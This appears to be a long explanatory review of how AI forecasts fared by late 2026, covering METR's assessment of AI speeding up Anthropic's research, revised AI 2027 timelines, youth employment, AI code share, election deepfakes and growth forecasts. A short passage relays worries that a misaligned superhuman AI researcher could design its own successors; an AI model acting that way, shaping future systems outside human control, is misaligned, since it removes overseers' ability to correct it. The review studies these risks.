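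The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is based on one way of analysing the scores. Other ways gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

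The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress. 1.4 is probably closer to the truth under the first explanation, and 1.9 under the second. There isn't enough public data to tell which is right.

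METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation using the all-developer figure gives 1.3 times.

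METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

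The hidden evidence may well be stronger than the published index, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying this. But METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust the judgement of a small team that found the question hard.

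METR disclosed the pressures on that judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access if it criticised a company's redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

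Anthropic's public statements had been more reassuring than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a document published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In an unpublished version, the company put its central estimate just under 2. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up by a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

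The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when progress is going, or Anthropic expects it to go, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it.

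METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious about the models of mid-July. It agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Measurements of this kind can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. When the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, choosing between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "about 2" is mainly a decision about what to tell people.

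### Why 1.7 times the pace is more than 1.7 times the productivity

Lifland and colleagues also estimate that AI is speeding up its own development by a factor of 1.7. They argue that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Cotra makes this argument for a doubling, and the same reasoning applies to a factor of 1.7.

Progress in AI comes from growth in effective compute, which depends on both computing power and algorithms. AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If each normally provides half of the growth and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, because the average of 1 and 2.4 is 1.7.

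Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour gives diminishing returns. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally. In that case, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and going 2.4 times as fast takes 2.4², or almost six, times as much labour. If *L* is the labour uplift, then

overall pace = ½ + ½√*L*

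| Labour uplift (*L*) | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |

Making staff 1.7 times as productive would therefore raise the overall pace by only about 15%.

Cotra allows for uncertainty in these assumptions and concludes that doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of roughly 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for the loss of easy ideas by hiring more people and buying more chips. Hiring has not sped up to match the faster research, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at the new pace.

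Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of 4 by comparing AI with faster staff. A company has that uplift if it would be just as happy with no AI and staff who could think, write code and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. By the same definition, an uplift of 10 is much more useful than giving each researcher nine assistants, because added people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order.

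### Has AI really made researchers that much faster?

The argument for a large AI-driven acceleration is weakest where it relies on staff's own estimates of their uplift. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, surprisingly close to her own estimate. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That survey supported the opposite conclusion, that the company's models were not close to automating research, so METR doubts such surveys even when they don't make AI look powerful.

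The amount of code Anthropic produces is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used this figure in several standard economic models to estimate the uplift from coding agents alone. Every estimate was above 2, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI may write longer code than people do for the same job.

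An uplift of "more than 2" could mean 6 or 10, but it does not show that Anthropic had reached either. In April, the Redwood Research article described even an uplift of 4 as very unlikely. For AI to account for a pace of 1.7 by October, the uplift would have had to rise very quickly over the summer, unless Cotra's formula overstates the uplift needed. A smaller uplift is enough if labour matters more than experimental computing power. For example, replacing the formula's square root with a power of 0.7 lowers the required uplift from 5.8 to about 3.5.

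If computing power is instead a severe bottleneck, the requirement is much higher and perhaps impossible to meet. The same calculation could then be a reason to doubt METR's guess of 80%. Anyone who thinks labour cannot easily replace experiments should suspect that something other than AI caused more of the acceleration.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast under revision

AI progress soon fell behind the forecast in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75%. The group moved its median forecasts later in December 2025, then began moving them earlier again in April 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029.

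On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group expected that milestone during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows the work. They named METR's assessment as the biggest reason. They reckon that an AI-driven pace of 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario, which reaches that pace in about April 2027. If events had moved at 75% of the scenario's pace since its publication, they would now be about five months behind it.

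The 65% and 75% figures summarise many measurable quantities in 2025, while the five-month lead concerns only the speed-up from AI. The lead therefore doesn't show that the scenario has become accurate overall, but it is important because that speed-up drives the whole second half of the story.

METR's result was much higher than the group's own model had predicted. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive they had, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a group known for expecting a fast takeoff greatly underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, which would also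 be too low.

METR's estimate may be too high, though. METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, in which case AI's share of the acceleration would bring the pace to about 1.24. Greenblatt's forecast would then have been fine, and Anthropic's pace would be close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues estimate for May. A forecaster who had given 1.7 less than a 4% chance had some reason to suspect that the measurement was too high, as well as some reason to change the model.

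The group tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
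| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later if the runs must also match the May estimate of 1.2, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical run that reaches 1.7 in November. Several of the other methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier. But most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the index overstates progress or staff overestimate their uplift, several of these dates will be too early.

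The group has moved its dates later and then earlier within a year. People who follow the evidence should revise their forecasts, but these revisions also show how much the group's forecasts depend on a few uncertain measurements. The November forecast should have the same wide margins of error as the August one.

### Why some people expect 2027 to be faster still

Cotra mainly argues that the acceleration could compound, with each better model helping to produce the next one sooner. She calculates that simply extending this process leads to superintelligence within about a year. She considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, ahead even of the Hugging Face attack.

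That calculation does not rule out obstacles. As the previous section explained, the loop speeds up only if better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. The doubling of the pace over the past year is some evidence that this condition holds, but most of that year's research still relied on people. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

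Mowshowitz was less surprised than most by METR's result, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. People inside the AI companies had also been saying for some time that what they knew made them expect AI to advance quickly. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who had to change their mind a lot in November should ask why they had discounted those warnings. One answer is that employees of a company about to sell shares had an interest in making its technology sound powerful, but METR's investigation supported what they had said.

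Unreleased models also strengthen the case. Including them raises METR's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the results then no longer fit a single jump in progress when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, although the company's public models alone could be read that way. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, outsiders will increasingly underestimate how fast AI is improving.

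Mowshowitz also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz fears this outcome and thinks it will probably kill everyone if it comes that soon. Lifland and colleagues also want the companies to pause or slow down, because they do not think any company is on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. They worry that a misaligned one would design its successors.

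### Reasons for doubt

The most serious objection is that progress on benchmarks is not the same as progress in research. Benchmarks need answers that a program can check, and models improve fastest on tasks with such answers because training can reward correct ones automatically. But it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

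METR took this objection seriously in its next set of tests, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

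The failure to design a useful test is especially relevant because designing tests is part of both METR's job and AI research. It makes full automation look further off than the coding results alone do. But it does not disprove the acceleration, because AI can make research much faster while people supply the judgement.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work than the well-known forecasts suggest. Extending METR's measurements with the capabilities index implies that the best model on 1 September had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, meaning it could complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. Data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI put the horizon at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, though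 the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times when Naam compares the same models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Part of this gap is to be expected, because METR's benchmark times resemble those of its contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced insiders. If OpenAI measured tasks by how long its experienced staff would need, that difference could explain much of the 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it. Naam also responds to the criticism that some real tasks may be impossible, which matters a great deal at an 80% success threshold. If a fifth of all tasks fail because someone described them badly or the necessary data do not exist, even a perfect AI could not exceed 80% success at any task length.

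Naam's figures are stronger evidence against full automation in 2027 than against a speed-up now. An assistant that usually succeeds at 12-minute jobs can save a researcher who checks each result and tries again a lot of time, but it cannot run a three-month project by itself. Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google in this respect, but it has not released data detailed enough to show it. Naam calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

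Acceleration at one company might also not mean that the field as a whole is accelerating. For example, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he examined. But OpenAI had been growing roughly 3- to 4-fold a year, and Anthropic 10-fold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing at that rate once it made up most of the total. The all-developer figure of 1.4 raises a similar question about AI's abilities, since some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may have been catching up.

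The jump that came with Mythos may also have had a simpler cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the first Mythos model may have belonged to a new, larger class. If so, the gain came partly from extra computing power, and progress might later slow down. The article also suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks. METR's finding about training compute counts against the size explanation, but most of the evidence for that finding is not public.

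The index itself also has problems. METR noted that Anthropic's models are running out of benchmark questions they cannot answer, which makes recent scores less reliable, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, but nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

These doubts make an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times uncertain, but the best guess is still that AI is speeding up its own development. Nearly all of METR's estimates are above 1, and the growth in code also suggests acceleration. The doubts apply more strongly to the claim that AI will go from helping researchers a great deal to replacing them within a year.

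### What would settle the question in 2027

The pace of progress across all developers will be the most useful measure to watch. If AI is driving an acceleration that compounds, that pace should rise above 1.4 during 2027, even if computing power grows no faster than before. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, or got a one-time gain from a larger model, its own figure should fall back towards 1.4 or lower. If Anthropic's figure stayed at 2, that would be harder to interpret. On Cotra's account, it would mean that AI was helping researchers more and more, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

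OpenAI and Google can provide a separate test by repeating their internal measurements of real work, and Anthropic could publish comparable ones. If horizons at 80% success on that work grow from minutes to days by the end of 2027, Naam's main objection will be much weaker. If they are still under an hour while benchmark scores keep climbing, forecasters should stop using those scores to predict when research will be automated. METR can also keep asking models to design tests. If its staff regularly chose to use a model's designs, that model would have some of the judgement that the 2026 models lacked.

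Better evidence about the cause would help too. Many developers now refuse to work without AI, so the kind of trial METR ran in 2025 may no longer be possible. A company could instead randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams with last year's. This would show how much a year of progress in AI speeds up research, though not the total speedup from AI.

Some of the forecasts can also soon be checked. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the summer, the February date from the group's full model will look too early. If there is none by the end of 2027, most of the methods in the table will have been wrong, and only the extension of staff reports could still be right. If an AI company no longer needed its human researchers in 2027, sceptics who ruled this out because they thought judgement was too hard for AI would be proved wrong. A deliberate slowdown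 would make it impossible to test the group's dates or to see how fast AI would otherwise have improved.

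## Did jobs, elections and the economy change as predicted?

Jobs, elections and the economy have changed more slowly than the boldest forecasts of 2023 to 2025 predicted. AI has not caused mass unemployment, and researchers who studied the 2024 elections found no sign that deepfakes decided one. But AI has probably made it harder for some young people to find a first job. It also writes most of the code at Anthropic, and American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads in 2026.

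### Exposed jobs and lost jobs

In March 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Some readers took this as a forecast of lost jobs. SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), written for human-resources managers, reported a prediction that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated".

An exposed job is one in which AI could do some of the tasks. Goldman's economists reviewed the tasks of more than 900 occupations and judged that about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree. They judged that AI could take over a quarter to a half of the work in those. Goldman's total is in full-time equivalents, so it adds up parts of jobs. Four accountants who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI would count as one exposed full-time job, even if all four stayed employed.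 The bank estimated that AI might replace a much smaller share, 7% of US jobs, according to RTTNews.

Employment statistics cannot refute the 300 million figure, since it describes what AI could do and has no deadline. An exposed occupation can even grow. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, describes two opposing effects: AI can replace workers, or it can make them more productive and so increase demand for what they do. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *A* times as much, and prices fall in proportion. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about *ε*%, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

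*A*^(*ε* − 1)

If output per worker doubles, employers need 29% fewer people when *ε* is 0.5, the same number when it is 1, and 41% more when it is 1.5. So even perfect knowledge of AI's abilities would not be enough to forecast employment.

Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, predicted job losses. "There will be no programmers in five years," he said in 2023, according to The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left*. He later explained that he meant traditional coders. The deadline is 2028, and the narrower version will be hard to grade because it is unclear whether someone who spends the day directing AI agents counts as a traditional coder.

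Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years* quotes a bolder claim that Mostaque made in July 2023. He said outsourced coders in India "up to level three programmers" would be gone in a year or two, whereas "in France, you'll never fire a developer." Two years later, India's technology industry still employed more than five million people. Not all of them were coders, but Mostaque had predicted that the outsourced coders would be gone, not just fewer, and the prediction failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists another failed prediction, a 2025 post predicting that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

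### What happened to young workers

The best evidence that AI has affected jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the sampled firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

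Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

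Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them instead of helping them do it, as one would expect if AI were responsible. The gap also remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, which could mean that education is the real cause or that AI is replacing the sort of knowledge people learn at university.

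The French pattern is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the difference at about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. But fewer young people were leaving permanent jobs too, with departures down 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

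Canadian data point the other way:

| Country and measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US: employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in the jobs that AI should affect least. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" of AI substantially reducing hiring or increasing departures. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to US tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth as other possible explanations. In jobs that involve a lot of coding, the hiring rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above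 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

This is not conclusive even for Canada. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than those from less exposed ones, though it found that the risk of unemployment in the highly exposed occupations began rising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The Canadian age group also runs from 15 to 29, so it includes teenagers with summer jobs as well as graduates, and the average could easily hide a problem specific to new graduates.

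AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American and French occupations, but nobody knows by how much. Company announcements are poor evidence of the effect because, as DG Trésor notes, employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. A Banque de France (2026) analysis of euro-area firms found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth, but this may only mean that growing firms can afford more AI.

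### Who writes the code

The spread of AI is easier to measure in programming, because companies can count lines of code. Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months failed as a general claim. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* puts the share of code written by AI at about 25% for Google in late 2024 and 30% for Microsoft in mid-2025. The two companies may count differently, but both figures are far below 90%.

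The prediction was also wrong about Anthropic itself at the deadline. In autumn 2025 Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that this applied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic added to its shared projects, with a minority of teams at 90%. Redwood expected the company as a whole to reach that level 9 to 15 months after the prediction. Anthropic's figure of over 90% is for September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. If that was the first month above 90%, Redwood's estimate was also slightly too early.

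Amodei also said that after twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written on the prediction's anniversary by someone who had expected to laugh at it, judged that AI might well be producing 90% or more of new lines by then. That is a guess about all the world's code, and it could be right even if programmers' work has changed little, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of minor tools and tests, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the programmer's work.

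Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. A commenter expected a factor of at least four, and objected that Redwood's guess could be true only if the quality of Anthropic's code had dropped a lot. Employment and value added are a better sign of change than AI's share of the code. In both the United States and France, employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years while value added has risen, according to Insee (2026), the French statistics office. Output per worker must therefore have grown, though AI may not be the only reason.

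Anthropic had advantages as a first adopter. It could use its models before selling them, its staff knew how they worked, and it did not have to persuade another company's lawyers that sharing code with its models was safe. Amodei could see this change coming from inside the company, but he spoke as though it would happen just as quickly everywhere else.

### From an ability to an effect

At the start of 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Newport writes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that agents had become impressive at programming, but that no comparable agents appeared for other kinds of work. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

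To change an industry, an AI that can sometimes do a task must also be reliable enough, and cheap enough even after counting the cost of having people check its work. Businesses must fit it into their routines, the law must allow its use, and customers and staff must trust it.

Reliability and cost depend on each other. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, and checking AI's attempt takes 15 minutes. If AI succeeds with probability *p* and the worker redoes every failure, the expected time in minutes is

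15 + 60(1 − *p*)

| AI's success rate | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | None |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 25% |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 55% |
| 95% | 18 minutes | 70% |

More generally, AI saves time only when its success rate is higher than the time needed to check its work divided by the time needed to do the task without it. This helps explain why programming came first. A programmer can check code by running it, whereas checking a legal opinion may take nearly as long as writing one. The formula also holds only if the worker catches every mistake. If a missed mistake could seriously harm a client or patient, even a 95% success rate may not be enough.

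Firms can take longer to integrate AI into their work than to adopt it. More than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees said they were using generative AI at the start of 2026, according to the Banque de France's *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* (2026). Most relied on general-purpose tools, mainly for administration and sales. Only 31% of the firms using it saw productivity gains, and 38% named a lack of uses as the main obstacle. Genre and Parpais, who analysed the survey, think the harder problem now is turning AI into lasting improvements in how firms work. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, with a moderately negative effect on employment.

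Employment law influences which workers are harmed by a change. Mostaque made this point crudely by contrasting India with France. Strong protection for permanent employees gives French firms a reason to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and Bergeaud and colleagues found this pattern. But American firms, which can dismiss people much more easily, have also adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young workers, so employment law is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may be easier everywhere to leave a vacancy unfilled than to work out which experienced employee AI could replace.

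A lack of trust in AI can keep firms from using it even when they have the skills. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, compared firms in twelve euro-area countries and found that French firms reported markedly lower use of AI than the others, even after accounting for size and industry. French firms were less likely to report a shortage of AI skills but more likely to cite concerns about data, privacy and ethics.

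### Deepfakes and elections

Before the 2024 elections, AI could already produce deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos of real people. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won easily, and US regulators later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million.

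The feared wave of AI fakes that would decide elections did not come. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI-made fakes that went viral during the UK general election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections. They found no evidence that these changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 deepfakes from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, for example because a candidate had used AI to translate a speech. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption.

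These studies cannot rule out smaller effects, because researchers see little of what people send each other privately and nobody can easily measure whether a video changed someone's vote. But the warnings were about fakes swinging elections. To do that, even a realistic fake must reach undecided voters, who must believe it and give it more weight than everything else they know about the candidates.

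Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing Poynter, that advertisers had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That would put the 2024 figure at about $60,000 at most. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the ads.

Much of this was ordinary advertising. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to a Fortune report that month. Campaigns evidently thought the ads were worth paying for, but the spending doesn't show that the ads changed anyone's vote. People who warned about 2024 were right that AI would become a normal tool of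 political persuasion, but they were at least two years early, and many had been looking for anonymous forgeries when the money came from established political groups.

### Economic growth

Goldman also forecast that generative AI could raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, and lift productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points over ten years. The bank's summary gives no start date for the ten years. A 7% rise spread evenly over ten years is about 0.7% a year.

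Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of US tasks that AI might affect and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within a decade. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4% on each, the gain is

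0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The result depends heavily on the 23%, which reflects one of the hurdles between what AI can do and its effect on the economy. If firms automated every exposed task at the same saving, the gain would be 2.9%. If each task also saved twice as much, the gain would be 5.8%. That is not far from Goldman's number, although Goldman was forecasting world output and Acemoglu US productivity. BNP Paribas notes that economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary with their assumptions.

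Acemoglu took the savings from experiments with early models and the 23% from a study of AI that recognises images. Models have improved a lot since then, so both inputs now look too low for a forecast to 2034. The calculation also leaves out scientific discoveries made by AI, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

National productivity figures cannot yet show which forecast is closer. US labour productivity fell by more than 1% in 2022 and grew by more than 2% in 2024, a swing more than four times the yearly effect implied by Goldman's 7%. Even a strong year in 2025 or 2026 would fit either forecast, since productivity often rises for a year or two without any new technology. Surveys of firms measure the effect more directly. Fewer than a third of French users had seen gains by early 2026, so the effect there was still limited, though well above zero.

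Building a data center adds to a country's output immediately, even if the AI inside never makes anyone more productive. Insee warns that a sharp correction in AI investment would have a major impact on the US economy. Neither forecast is about the effects of this spending, so faster growth during a construction boom is weak evidence for Goldman's forecast, and a slump afterward would be weak evidence for Acemoglu's.

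### Do forecasters overrate the speed of social change?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who studied the deepfakes, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. If they are right, forecasters who predict social upheaval from rapid progress in AI will keep being too early. The record so far partly supports them:

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
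|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes swing elections | 2024 | No sign of it; AI-made ads became common two years later |
| Mostaque: most outsourced coders in India gone | Mid-2025 | Failed, too fast |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Failed; Anthropic reported it for September 2026 |
| Altman: agents may change companies' output | End of 2025 | Not met outside programming |
| Mostaque: no programmers | 2028 | Open |
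| Goldman: world output up 7% | No start date | Open |
| Acemoglu: productivity up by at most 0.66% | 2034 | Open, probably too low |

All four forecasts that have come due predicted faster change than occurred. But this small sample, like the predictions in *2025 in AI predictions*, leans towards bold claims about the near future. A forecast of very slow change could also have failed. For example, a 2024 prediction that AI would play no real part in American campaigns for a decade would already be wrong.

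Amodei was about a year early on Anthropic's code, and the warnings about AI in elections were about two years early on its widespread use, though not on its power to change results. Neither case looks like a lag of decades. In both, people who wanted to use AI could decide to do so almost on their own. A campaign risks little by publishing a clumsy AI-made ad, and no one has to reorganise a business around it. Mostaque's forecast about India missed by much more, and it required thousands of clients and outsourcing firms to change their contracts and routines at once.

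It is therefore more useful to ask how many people have to agree before an AI ability has its effect, and how badly a mistake would hurt them, than to apply a single rule that social change takes longer than expected. On that basis, one would expect AI to spread quickly through software and advertising, and slowly through hospitals and courts.

Past delays in adopting new technology could also be a poor guide if AI becomes able to do whole jobs. A firm has to reorganize its work to use a tool that does a third of someone's tasks, but it could add an AI that works like a new remote employee with much less disruption. Aschenbrenner expected such systems to arrive before firms had finished adopting the weaker ones, so the economic effect would come suddenly. No one has yet tested this, because the agents of 2025 and 2026 still needed people to assign and check much of their work.

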